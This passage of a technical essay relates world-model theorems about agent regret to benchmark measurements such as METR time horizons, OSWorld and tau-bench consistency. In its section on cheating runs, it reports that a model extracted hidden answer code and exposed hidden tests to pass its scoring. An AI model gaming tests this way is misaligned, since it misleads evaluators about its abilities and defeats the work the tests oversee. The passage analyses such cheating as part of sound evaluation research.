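### Average regret instead of the worst case

Nayebi's theorem requires only a low mean regret, δ̄, over the probe goals. An agent can meet this condition and still choose badly at a few values of k. The observer therefore adds up the probabilities of pressing B at every k from 0 to m, subtracts one half and divides by m, rather than relying on a single switching point.

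In the shop with p = 0.9 and ten attempts, a perfect agent presses B at the nine values of k from 0 to 8, so the estimate is 8.5/10 = 0.85. If an agent presses the wrong button a fifth of the time at every k, the sum is 9 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.2 = 7.6, and the estimate falls to 0.71. If it makes no other mistakes, its average regret is about 0.18. Cifuentes's observer would do better, because this agent still favours the right button at every k.

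Nayebi's bound is

mean |p̂ − p| ≤ 2t × mean √( p(1 − p)/m ) + δ̄/c + a term proportional to 1/m

with the constants

c = 4γ/(1 + 2γ)  and  t = √( (1 + 2γ)/(1 − 2γ) )

Here γ can be any number between 0 and 1/2, so one can choose the value that gives the lowest bound. A bet is clear if the better branch has a chance of at least 1/2 + γ, and close otherwise. On a clear bet, always pressing the wrong button gives a regret of at least c, so an agent with regret δ presses it with a probability of at most δ/c. On a close bet, a wrong press adds little regret, and the proof allows for the agent getting all of these bets wrong. The close bets all lie within t standard deviations of the mean number of successes, which produces the first term of the bound.

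With γ = 1/4, a bet is clear if the better branch has at least a 75% chance of winning. An agent that takes the worse branch at those odds wins 25% of the time instead of 75%, a regret of 2/3, so c = 2/3. The other constant, t, is √3, about 1.73. An average regret of 0.2 by itself adds 0.30 to the error bound, and one of 0.01 adds 0.015.

Deeper goals reduce the other two terms but not the regret term. As γ approaches 1/2, c approaches 1, so the regret term is never smaller than δ̄. In the worst-case theorems, by contrast, deep enough goals make the error arbitrarily small for any permitted δ.

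A tighter proof would not fix this. An agent could bet perfectly on four fifths of all transitions but treat the rest, which are impossible, as certain. Its regret would be 1 on every probe goal about one of those impossible transitions and close to 0 elsewhere, so its average regret would be 0.2. The estimates for those transitions would be 1 instead of 0, so the mean error would also be 0.2, however deep the goals are.

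### How low the average has to be

In an environment with many states, a small mean error is easy to achieve. As in the 20-state environment, guessing zero for every transition gives a mean error of 1 divided by the number of states. Nayebi's bound is informative only if it is lower than this, which sets a ceiling on average regret even for unlimited goal depth:

| Number of states | Mean error from guessing zero | Average regret must be below (γ = 1/4) |
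|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.033 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.0067 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.00067 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 0.00000067 |

Other values of γ can raise the ceiling by at most half, to the figure in the middle column.

Low average regret is easy to achieve for the same reason. An agent that always presses A, as if no transition ever happened, is right about every impossible transition, and in a large environment nearly all transitions are impossible. With 20 states, five equally likely outcomes for each action and 100 attempts per goal, its average regret is about 0.044. With 1,000 states it would be about 0.001, so an agent with an average regret of 0.01 in an environment of that size would have about ten times the regret of one that always presses A.

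The proof bounds the error for each transition separately, so the averages of error and regret can both be restricted to a chosen set of transitions, such as those that can happen. If each action has five equally likely outcomes, guessing a probability of zero for each of them gives a mean error of 0.2. An average regret below 0.13 is then low enough to guarantee a smaller error, provided the goals are deep enough. But choosing this set requires already knowing which outcomes are possible, and in a web shop that knowledge is a large part of what a world model would contain.

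Nayebi's average gives equal weight to every combination of state, action, next state and k, whereas a benchmark averages over its own tasks, such as customers' requests in a shopping benchmark. A 1% failure rate on the benchmark therefore does not mean that δ̄ is 0.01. Nayebi acknowledges that the result depends on the choice of goals, writing that no theorem can force an agent to distinguish internal states that the goals never test.

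### Predicting observations

For environments with hidden state, Nayebi, unlike Cifuentes, asks only whether the agent can predict what it will observe. The agent bets on whether an event, such as a confirmation page appearing, will follow a given series of actions. If its average regret over many bets is low, it must usually bet on the more likely outcome when the odds are clearly uneven.

This is not enough to recover the probabilities. Nayebi constructs an environment in which a hidden coin toss at the start determines everything the agent later observes. An agent that gives heads a 60% chance and one that gives it a 90% chance would place the same bet every time.

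Nayebi tells them apart by letting the agent choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. If the agent prefers the event to a 60% lottery but prefers a 70% lottery to the event, it puts the event's probability between the two. With K evenly spaced lotteries, the mean squared error of the recovered probabilities is at most 2δ̄ + 1/(4K²). Always guessing 1/2 gives a squared error of at most 0.25, so the bound guarantees an improvement only if average regret is below 0.125. It guarantees a root-mean-square error of 0.1 only if average regret is below 0.005. These limits are the same for any number of states, but they depend on the events and histories in the test, and the result covers only those.

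Nayebi also proved that low regret requires memory. Suppose two histories end on the same checkout page, but in one the shop has already charged the card. If the correct bets for the two histories are opposite, an agent whose memory does not distinguish them will sometimes bet wrong on at least one of them. With γ = 1/4, the agent's average regret is at least one third of the share of test cases in which it confuses such histories. If that share is 30%, its average regret is at least 0.10.

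Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, obtained a similar result for agents that have to work out which of several environments they are in. If two environments require different actions at a state that every good policy is likely to pass through, an agent that is close to optimal in both must remember something that tells them apart. As in Nayebi's theorem, this shows that the memory contains a distinction, but not that it contains a full set of transition probabilities. To recover those probabilities, Yamin and colleagues must also assume that the memory is sufficient to predict the values of a special set of test goals.

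### Resets and changed environments

A benchmark usually starts each run from a fresh copy of the environment. Goyal and Yadav assume such resets in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets* (2026), which covers environments with hidden state (POMDPs). An observer can use the resets to recreate a history and question the agent about it repeatedly. Goyal and Yadav showed that any agent that is optimal on a rich enough class of goals must implicitly have a model that predicts its observations. The observer can also use inexact resets that leave the agent with approximately the right belief state, which adds a small error but exponentially reduces the number of samples needed.

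The assumption that the environment can be reset fits benchmarks better than the assumption that every state can be reached from every other, since loading a fresh copy of a simulated shop restores even a deleted account. But the theorem requires an optimal agent, and zero regret is a much stricter condition than those of Cifuentes and Nayebi.

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) varies the environment instead of the agent's goal. An experimenter makes *local interventions*, each of which sets or alters one variable by a rule that doesn't depend on the others. Suppose a doctor chooses between two treatments, and the experimenter controls how common a hidden condition is. The first treatment cures 90% of patients without the condition and 30% of those with it, while the second cures 60% of patients in either group. A perfect agent switches to the second treatment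 once more than half the patients have the condition, so an experimenter who finds the switching point learns something about the treatments' effects.

Richens and Everitt define regret as the loss in expected utility, measured as a difference rather than a ratio. Their theorem requires this loss to be at most δ under every mixture of local interventions. If δ is zero, the agent's choices determine the causal model exactly in almost all environments, and for small δ the error in the model grows in proportion to δ. Richens and colleagues point out that a causal model goes beyond transition probabilities because it includes which variables influence which. For example, if an online shop always shows "out of stock" together with a grey order button, an agent can predict both without knowing whether the label controls the button. It needs to know that only if someone changes the label.

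The theorem covers single decisions that do not affect the environment, so it does not apply to an agent whose clicks determine the next page. According to Yamin and colleagues, Ceriscioli and Mohan extended it to sequential decisions in 2025. The theorem also assumes that the agent knows which intervention the experimenter made. Richens and Everitt argue that this makes the conclusion stronger, because coping with unannounced changes requires at least as much knowledge. But the observer must know the agent's exact policy for each intervention, and Levine lists as an open problem the number of experiments needed if each yields only one sampled action.

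The conditions of these theorems compare as follows:

| Theorem | Kind of policy | Kind of regret | Level required | Goals required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richens and colleagues | Deterministic, sees the full state | Worst case | Below 1 | All goals up to depth n; the proof uses only probe goals |
| Cifuentes, random choices | May act at random | Worst case | Below 1/2 | All goals up to depth 2m + 1; the proof uses only probe goals |
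| Cifuentes, hidden state | May act at random, sees only observations | Worst case | Below 1/2 | The same goals, defined by hidden states, with no time limit |
| Cifuentes, fewer goals | Deterministic | Worst case | Below 1/2 | Choices between two fixed sequences, up to depth 6m + 1 |
| Nayebi, full state | May act at random | Average | Below 1 divided by the number of states, to improve on guessing zero | Probe goals for all transitions, equally weighted |
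| Nayebi, hidden state | May act at random, sees only observations | Average | Below 0.125, to be sure of improving on a guess of 1/2 | Choices between predicted events and lotteries |
| Goyal and Yadav | Optimal, in an environment with resets | None allowed | 0 | A rich enough class of goals |
| Richens and Everitt | Makes one decision, knows what has changed | Worst case over changed environments | Small; 0 for an exact model | One objective under all mixtures of local interventions |

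## METR's time horizons for software tasks

METR, a research nonprofit, measures the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is how long skilled humans need for tasks that an agent completes with a 50% success rate. At the time, OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

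In a note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) describes the time horizon as the amount of human labour that an agent can replace with a 50% success rate. A two-hour horizon does not mean that an agent can work alone for two hours, since agents usually finish a task much faster than people do.

### How METR arrives at a horizon

According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR first times people on each task. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to work as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. These people are new to the project, as a freelancer would be, and someone who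 already knew the code would often be faster.

The agent then attempts each task in six independent runs, with a limit on time and on the amount of text it can generate. A program scores each run as a success or a failure, and METR's staff review runs in which the agent may have cheated. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the results. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write the curve in a form equivalent to

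log( P / (1 − P) ) = α − β log₂ t

where P is the agent's probability of success on a task of length t. The left side is the natural logarithm of the odds of success. The number α reflects how capable the agent is, and β is the amount by which the log odds fall each time the length doubles.

At the 50% horizon the odds of success are even and their logarithm is 0, so log₂ t = α/β. At the 80% horizon the odds are 4 to 1 and their logarithm is 1.39, so log₂ t = (α − 1.39)/β. The smaller β is, the further apart the two horizons are. METR estimated a 50% horizon of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. A METR researcher commenting on the blog post *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* gave an 80% horizon of 42 minutes for what was probably the same model. These figures imply a β of about 0.47, so each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by a little over a third.

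A horizon describes a model together with its harness. When METR moved its tests to different software in 2026, it ran five models on the same tasks in both the old and new systems. Two of them, GPT-4o and o3, scored significantly higher in the old system. o3's horizon was 94 minutes in the old system and 78 minutes in the new one.

### The task suite and the latest figures

The tasks are self-contained, with instructions such as "implement this function" or "train this classifier". In the 2026 revision, METR enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks by adding 73 and removing 15. It also changed 53 others, mostly because their descriptions were confusing, their scoring contained errors or they were easy to cheat on. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

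The new suite changed some estimates considerably, raising GPT-5's horizon by 55% and lowering that of one version of GPT-4 by 57%. It also shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so part of the faster growth may come from the choice of tasks.

In March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the exact number literally because the model could already do most of the tasks in the suite. In June, METR (2026) measured a time horizon of about 11 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol using its standard scoring.

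| Model | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |

The first three rows come from the revision of the suite and predate METR's March 2026 correction to its calculations. In May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

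On 20 November 2026, METR published an update with longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks of about one working week and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

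### Errors in the human times

METR had timed people on only five of the 31 longest tasks in its revised suite. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of all the tasks lack a valid human time, often because too few people succeeded. For these tasks, METR uses an expert's estimate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* by ErnestScribbler (2026), a systematic error in the task times as large as the typical difference between two people raised or lowered the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

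These errors matter a great deal for forecasting when agents will do a month's work, but much less for the theorems, which don't involve how long a task takes a person. If a "16-hour" task really takes a person seven hours, the agent's success rate on it is the same. A comparison with the theorems depends more on whether METR has counted the successes correctly and how they are distributed over the tasks.

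### Runs in which the agent cheats

METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using a strategy that the task forbids, to get a better score. GPT-5.6 Sol did this more often than any public model METR had tested in its usual harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another it packed code into its intermediate submissions that exposed the hidden tests. The model's horizon depends almost entirely on how METR scores such runs:

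| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's standard) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement of what the model can do.

Regret depends on the goal, and the first and last rows refer to different goals. If the goal is only to make the scoring program record a pass, an agent that extracts the answer has achieved it. To do so, it may have needed an accurate model of one part of its environment, the software that runs the test, but that is poor evidence that it can predict the behaviour of the program it was supposed to write. If the goal is to solve the task by permitted means, the run is a failure even if the agent could have solved the task honestly, because regret in the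 theorems depends on the policy the agent actually follows.

The second goal is awkward to state in the terms of the 2025 theorem, because no sub-goal there can mean "never open the hidden tests". One workaround is to include a record of any broken rules in the state. The goal is then to reach a state in which the work is done and the record is empty. However, no action can erase the record after the agent has broken a rule, so this environment violates the assumption that every state can be reached from every other.

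METR's standard treatment suits the second goal, but only if its reviewers find all the cheating. They search for it with language models and keywords, then check the suspicious runs themselves. Every case they miss counts as a success, so the failure rate is too low and is no longer a safe upper limit on regret. Leaving out the cheating runs makes an agent look more capable than it is if it cheats mainly on tasks it can't solve. For GPT-5.6 Sol, excluding those runs also left METR with no data on several informative long tasks.

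METR believes that the prompts in the harness and the exact wording of a task can also influence how often an agent cheats, so a cheating rate measured in one harness may not hold in another.

Even when an agent works honestly, a success means only that its result passed the automatic checks. METR found that agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole. A program can pass every test and still be unusable, for example because others can't maintain it. An agent can therefore have low regret on passing the tests but high regret on what the person who set the task wanted.

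### From 50% to higher success rates

Some policy could probably pass the checks on most of METR's tasks almost every time, so an agent's regret on them is close to its failure rate. At the 50% horizon, regret averages about 1/2. That is slightly too high for Cifuentes's theorem, and the 2025 theorem covers it only for deterministic agents.

Shorter tasks have lower failure rates, and the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model in 2025 for estimating how much lower. Ord assumed that an agent faces the same risk of failure in every minute of a task's length, and that a single failure ruins the run. This risk is the *hazard*. Success then declines like the remaining amount of a radioactive substance, with the 50% horizon h as its half-life:

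P = 2^(−t/h)

An agent with a 16-hour horizon completes a t-hour task with probability 2^(−t/16), so it completes 8-hour tasks 71% of the time and 32-hour tasks a quarter of the time. Its 80% horizon is 16 × log₂(1/0.8), or about 5 hours, and its 99% horizon is about 14 minutes.

Ord found that this model fitted METR's 2025 data reasonably well. METR's logistic curve may fall faster or more slowly, depending on β. In 2025, METR reported horizons of 56 minutes at 50% and about 15 minutes at 80% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a ratio of 3.7. The constant-hazard model always gives 3.1. The two figures for Opus 4.5 have a ratio of 7.6. The table applies each of these slopes to an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours:

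| Success rate | Constant hazard | Logistic curve, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's slope | Logistic curve, Opus 4.5's slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 80% | 5.2 hours | 4.3 hours | 2.1 hours |
| 87.5% | 3.1 hours | 2.5 hours | 55 minutes |
| 99% | 14 minutes | 12 minutes | 1 minute |
| 99.5% | 7 minutes | 6 minutes | 25 seconds |

The two logistic columns may differ partly by chance. Nguyen and Fithian compared METR's original method, which gives each AI its own slope β, with one that uses the same β for all AIs. The method with the shared slope predicted results on unseen tasks better on 11 of their 12 measures.

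The rows for 87.5% and 99.5% correspond to the limits of 0.125 and 0.005 on average regret in Nayebi's theorem for environments with hidden state. The theorem's bets are about what the agent will observe next, and METR's tasks don't measure success at such bets. If the same success rates held for them, an agent with a 16-hour horizon would meet the 0.125 limit on tasks of up to one to three hours and the 0.005 limit only on tasks of a few minutes or less.

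The last two rows are also extrapolations. To show with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 1%, an agent would have to complete about 300 different tasks without a failure, and METR's whole suite has 228. METR gives no 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. If the scoring program for one task in fifty rejected every answer, even a perfect agent would pass only 98% of the tasks.

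If the working week that Faisal mentions means a 50% horizon of 40 hours, then under the constant-hazard model the 80% horizon is about 13 hours and the 99% horizon is 35 minutes. When the 50% horizon doubles, the other two also double, provided the curve keeps the same shape. METR expects this to be roughly true at high success rates, because its 50% and 80% horizons have followed very similar trends.

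### Tasks of the same length

An agent with a 50% success rate on two-hour tasks might complete every task in half of its runs, or it might always complete half of the tasks and never the others. The logistic curve is the same in both cases, but the agent's regret is about 1/2 on every task in the first case, while in the second it is 0 on the tasks it completes and 1 on the rest.

When METR tested GPT-5, it estimated the model's time horizon at 2 hours and 17 minutes. It found that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, the agent always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

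If the hazard is the same for every task, Ord's model predicts that GPT-5 would succeed in 63% of runs on a 90-minute task and 40% on a three-hour one. The chance that all six runs of a task have the same result would then be only 3% to 7%, but all six had the same result on about two thirds of the tasks.

The hazard could still be constant within each task if some tasks are more hazardous than others. Suppose that hazards follow an exponential distribution, so that many tasks have a low hazard and a few have a very high one. Averaging over the tasks gives

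P = 1 / (1 + t/h)

The odds of success are then h/t, which is exactly METR's logistic curve with β = 0.69. The 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, close to the ratio METR measured for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR's curve cannot show whether the hazard within a task is constant, because a mixture of constant hazards can produce the same curve.

But even this mixture does not explain GPT-5's results. Under the mixture, the success rates of individual tasks at the 50% horizon are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so all six runs would agree on 2/7 (29%) of the tasks, less than half the share METR found. Most of GPT-5's failures on tasks of this length seem to come from particular tasks it could not do, rather than from accidents that could happen on any task.

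Nguyen and Fithian found the same tendency across 26 AIs and all 228 tasks. They grouped the runs by AI and task. If success depended only on the AI and the task's length, the runs in about 60% of these groups would all succeed or all fail, since many tasks are far too easy or too hard for a given AI. The actual share was 83%.

They also found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AIs, while difficulty rose steadily with length outside that range. Under a constant hazard, an agent with a half-life of 8 minutes would succeed on 84% of 2-minute tasks but only 7% of 30-minute tasks. Given the observed difficulties, a rise in the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is a much smaller improvement than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold.

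There is dispute over how much the variation in difficulty among tasks of equal length affects the 80% horizon. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* calculated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon in two ways. It was about 21 minutes for tasks of average difficulty for their length, but only 0.8 minutes for tasks picked at random, because very hard tasks lower the average success rate more than very easy ones raise it. The post concluded that METR's figure of 15 minutes was far too high.

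METR researchers replied that their curve already includes this variation. They fit it to all runs on all tasks, hard and easy, so its value at one hour estimates average success on one-hour tasks. The post's author conceded that METR's figure does not describe tasks of average difficulty but doubted that it describes randomly chosen tasks. A statistician who works with METR had also allowed for the variation and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. The statistician suspected that the post's analysis treated errors in estimated human times as real differences in difficulty. This explanation seems plausible because many of the long tasks have only estimated times.

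Whichever figure is right, an 80% horizon limits only average regret. Worst-case regret depends on tasks like those that GPT-5 always failed. Six straight failures do not prove that an agent can never succeed at a task, but even an agent with a 39% chance of success would fail six times in a row only 5% of the time. So GPT-5's regret was probably above 1/2 on most of these tasks, unless the tasks were broken.

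Leaving out the failed tasks would lower the worst-case regret, but it would also mean choosing the goals by their results. A fair test would define a class of tasks in advance, such as repairs to programs in one language, and measure regret on new tasks from that class.

### Why hours do not convert into goal depth

Suppose a task asks for a working web server, and the scoring program checks only whether the finished server passes a set of tests. In the 2025 theorem's terms, the goal is "eventually reach a state in which the tests pass". This goal has one sub-goal, so its depth is 1 whether a person needs ten minutes or a month to complete the task.

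The theorem's formula gives no guarantee at depth 1. The proof that no guarantee is possible at that depth covers only goals about the next step, so it doesn't apply to the goal of eventually passing the tests. But without a time limit, low regret on such a goal shows very little, because an agent that tried every possible program in turn would eventually pass even if it knew nothing about web servers. Allowing only one submission rules out that strategy, but it also violates the theorem's assumption about reachable states, because no sequence of actions leads back from a wrong submission.

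METR limits the time and text an agent can use, so an agent that tried every program would score zero. METR's results are therefore good evidence of skill. The theorem has no term for this kind of skill because its goals allow unlimited time.

One could object that a long task contains many sub-goals even if nobody checks them. METR gives the example of debugging a complex system, in which each repair reveals the next problem. If every route to a working system passes through the same twenty repairs in the same order, an agent that reaches the end has also achieved a goal of depth 20. Many tasks have no such fixed route, though, and the depth then depends on how finely one divides the work. The table shows what different divisions of a 16-hour task would imply for a deterministic agent with a regret of 1/2, assuming that the hazard is constant and p = 0.5:

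| Sub-goals in 16 hours | Success per sub-goal | Error bound of the 2025 theorem |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | none |
| 10 | 93.3% | 0.33 |
| 32 (one per half hour) | 97.9% | 0.18 |
| 192 (one every five minutes) | 99.6% | 0.07 |
| 960 (one per minute) | 99.93% | 0.03 |

The same measured horizon could therefore be compatible with no guarantee at all or with a fairly accurate model. The data that Nguyen and Fithian analysed include each task's length and family and the result of every run, but not the number of sub-goals in each task. The last column also assumes that the agent does equally well on every goal of that depth, including the probe goals, but METR's tasks are only a small sample of the possible goals.

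METR does not count repetitions of a task as one longer task, but the theorem's proof relies on such repetition. METR treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. In the theorem, solving them in a fixed order is a goal of depth 1,000. A probe goal is also a repetition, since the shopping agent has to attempt the same payment at least ten times. Under METR's rule, that would be a task of perhaps a minute, repeated for each attempt.

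## The same task run many times

A benchmark that runs each task once can estimate an agent's average success rate, but not its regret on any particular task. Regret compares the agent's chance of success with the best possible chance, and a single run yields only a success or a failure. A shopping agent that fails in its one attempt to return a faulty item might succeed in nine runs out of ten or in none. To estimate its chance of success, researchers have to run it on the same task repeatedly, each time from the same starting state.

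### Two ways to score repeated runs

*Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, and *pass^k* is the probability that all k succeed. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability s and the runs are independent,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − s)^k  and  pass^k = s^k

With s = 0.8 and ten runs, pass@k is almost 1 and pass^k is 0.11. Researchers can estimate pass^k for smaller k from the same runs by calculating the fraction of sets of k runs that contain no failure. If eight of ten runs succeed, 28 of the 45 possible pairs contain two successes, so pass^2 is about 0.62.

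Benchmarks average both measures over their tasks. As k grows, average pass@k approaches the share of tasks the agent can solve at all, and average pass^k approaches the share it never fails.

Pass@k became common in tests of code generation, where a programmer can try several versions of a program and keep one that works. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k in 2024 with τ-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents. In its airline tasks, a simulated customer asks for a refund or a new booking, and the agent has to follow the airline's policy while changing records in a database. The agent can't keep the best of several attempts, because a wrong refund would already have reached the customer.

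Results on τ-bench's successors often give only average success. In the airline ranking of OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench* (2026), GPT-5.1 led with 80.0% in November 2026. OpenRouter, which passes users' requests on to companies that host models, uses the benchmark to compare those companies rather than to find the most capable model. An average of 80% is compatible with a pass^10 anywhere from 11%, if the agent has the same chance of success on every task, to 80%, if it always completes four fifths of the tasks and never completes the rest.

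### Ten runs of a computer-use agent

Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, measured both quantities on OSWorld, a benchmark of about 360 desktop computer tasks such as editing a spreadsheet or changing a setting. They ran GPT-5 in the Agent S3 harness ten times on each task. The agent solved about 78% of the tasks at least once and about 36% in all ten runs. It had mixed results on about 42% of the tasks (roughly 150) and never solved about 22% (roughly 80).

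These figures show that the success rate varies across tasks. If every task had the same rate, a pass@10 of 78% would require that rate to be 14%, while a pass^10 of 36% would require it to be 90%.

Even ten runs per task leave a wide range of possible success rates. An agent with a true success rate of 74% would succeed in all ten runs about 5% of the time, because 0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05. If an agent does succeed in all ten, we can therefore be 95% confident that its success rate is above 74%. Regret is never larger than the failure rate, so we can be equally confident that regret is below 0.26.

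To establish a lower regret, the agent needs a longer series of successes:

| Regret to establish, with 95% confidence | Runs needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| At most 0.5 | 5 |
| At most 0.2 | 14 |
| At most 0.1 | 29 |
| At most 0.05 | 59 |
| At most 0.01 | 299 |

If one run fails, showing a regret of at most 0.01 takes 473 runs instead of 299.

A worst-case condition is harder to establish because it has to hold for every task. With 360 tasks and a 5% risk of error on each, some conclusions will probably be wrong. A simple correction is to divide the 5% by the number of tasks. Ten successes in ten runs then show only that the success rate is above 41%, which allows a regret of up to 0.59. Cifuentes's theorem for agents that act at random sets the limit on regret at 1/2. GPT-5 succeeded in all ten runs on about 130 OSWorld tasks, but this is not quite enough to establish that its regret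 is below 1/2 on every one of them. Thirteen runs per task, all successful, would have been enough, while a limit of 0.01 would require 884.

The agent must also stay the same across runs. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes reliability certificates for agents at banks, which could be cancelled in whole or in part if the model, its tools or its permissions change. Evidence about regret should also expire after such a change, because the changed agent has a different policy.

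### The tasks that GPT-5 never solved

If an agent fails all ten of ten runs, its success rate is below 26%, again with 95% confidence. The minimum regret this implies depends on the best possible success rate. If some policy can always complete the task, the agent's regret is above 0.74. If the best possible rate is only 50%, regret is above 0.48.

The number of unsolved tasks is better evidence about worst-case regret than any single unsolved task. Suppose GPT-5 had a regret of at most 1/2 on every task that some policy can always complete. It would then succeed at each of these tasks at least half the time, and the chance of it failing a given one ten times in a row would be below one in a thousand. Across 360 tasks, the chance of three or more being failed all ten times would be below 1%. So if at least three of the roughly 80 unsolved tasks can always be completed, GPT-5's worst-case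 regret on OSWorld is almost certainly above 1/2, and Cifuentes's theorem does not apply to any set of goals that includes those tasks.

The 2025 theorem allows any regret below 1, but only for deterministic agents. Mixed results on 42% of the tasks suggest that GPT-5 did not act deterministically, although variation in the desktop environment could also explain some of them. Even if the theorem did apply, ten failures are too few to tell an agent that succeeds 1% of the time from one that never succeeds. That difference matters because a regret of 0.99 would guarantee an error of at most 0.1 at p = 0.5 once the goal depth reached about 5,000, while a regret of 1 would guarantee nothing at any depth.

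### Why one run succeeds and another fails

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues investigated three possible causes of inconsistent results: randomness in the agent or the computer, ambiguous instructions, and differences in the agent's plan from run to run. They changed the conditions in separate experiments and ran each task three times under each condition. The experiments show whether a change helps, but not what percentage of failures each cause accounts for.

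To test the effect of randomness, the researchers made three smaller models always pick the most probable token and ran them on software that gives the same output for the same input. The share of tasks solved in all three runs rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for a Qwen model. Qwen still succeeded in 29.3% of individual runs. That figure would also have been 16.6% if the agent and the computer had behaved identically every time, so some variation must have come from the computer, perhaps from how quickly windows and pages loaded.

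The researchers tested the other causes on stronger models. The table gives the share of tasks solved in all three runs:

| Condition | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | 45.4% | 61.2% | 35.7% |
| Original instructions, cosmetic changes to the environment | 41.6% | 55.7% | 35.5% |
| Clarified instructions | 57.6% | 67.3% | 38.2% |
| Clarified instructions and a plan refined twice from earlier runs | 65.1% | 66.2% | 42.4% |
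| Original instructions, up to five retries with feedback | 63.2% | 70.6% | 63.4% |

With the original instructions, GPT-5 succeeded in every run on 45% of the tasks when each was run three times, but on only 36% when each was run ten times. It therefore fails at least once in ten runs on about a fifth of the tasks that look perfectly reliable after three.

The plans came from comparing an agent's successful and failed runs on the same task. They helped GPT-5 considerably but not Claude. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues suspect that the system comparing the runs missed much of what happened in Claude's, because Claude often solves tasks by writing code, which changes files without changing what is on the screen.

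When GPT-5 retried tasks after receiving only a message that its attempt had failed, its success rate rose from 57.6% to 64.5%, still well below the 78% of tasks that it solved at least once in ten fresh runs. An agent with retries has a different policy and hence a different regret. Many tasks outside a benchmark have no automatic check for failure, and some mistakes can't be undone.

### Consistency and regret

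*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 26 airline tasks from τ-bench and 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. Its twelve metrics cover consistency between runs, robustness to changed conditions, the agent's ability to predict its own success, and safety.

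They describe running each task five times, with the models' deliberate randomness switched off where possible. Their measure of *outcome consistency* is

C = the mean over all tasks of (2p̂ − 1)²

where p̂ is the share of an agent's runs on a task that succeed. C is 1 if all the runs on every task have the same result, and 0 if exactly half of the runs on every task succeed. It treats success and failure alike, unlike regret. For a single task that some policy can always complete, the measures compare as follows:

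| Success rate | Outcome consistency | Pass^10 | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 20% | 0.36 | almost 0 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.001 | 0.5 |
| 80% | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.2 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Rabanser and colleagues made this choice because, if an agent always fails at the same tasks, its users can learn to do those tasks themselves. Under a worst-case theorem, however, an agent that always fails at a solvable task is worse than one that fails half the time.

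Rabanser and colleagues found that outcome consistency was low across all models and had improved little in two years, even though accuracy had risen. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Agents tended to take the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more because they can solve a task in more ways.

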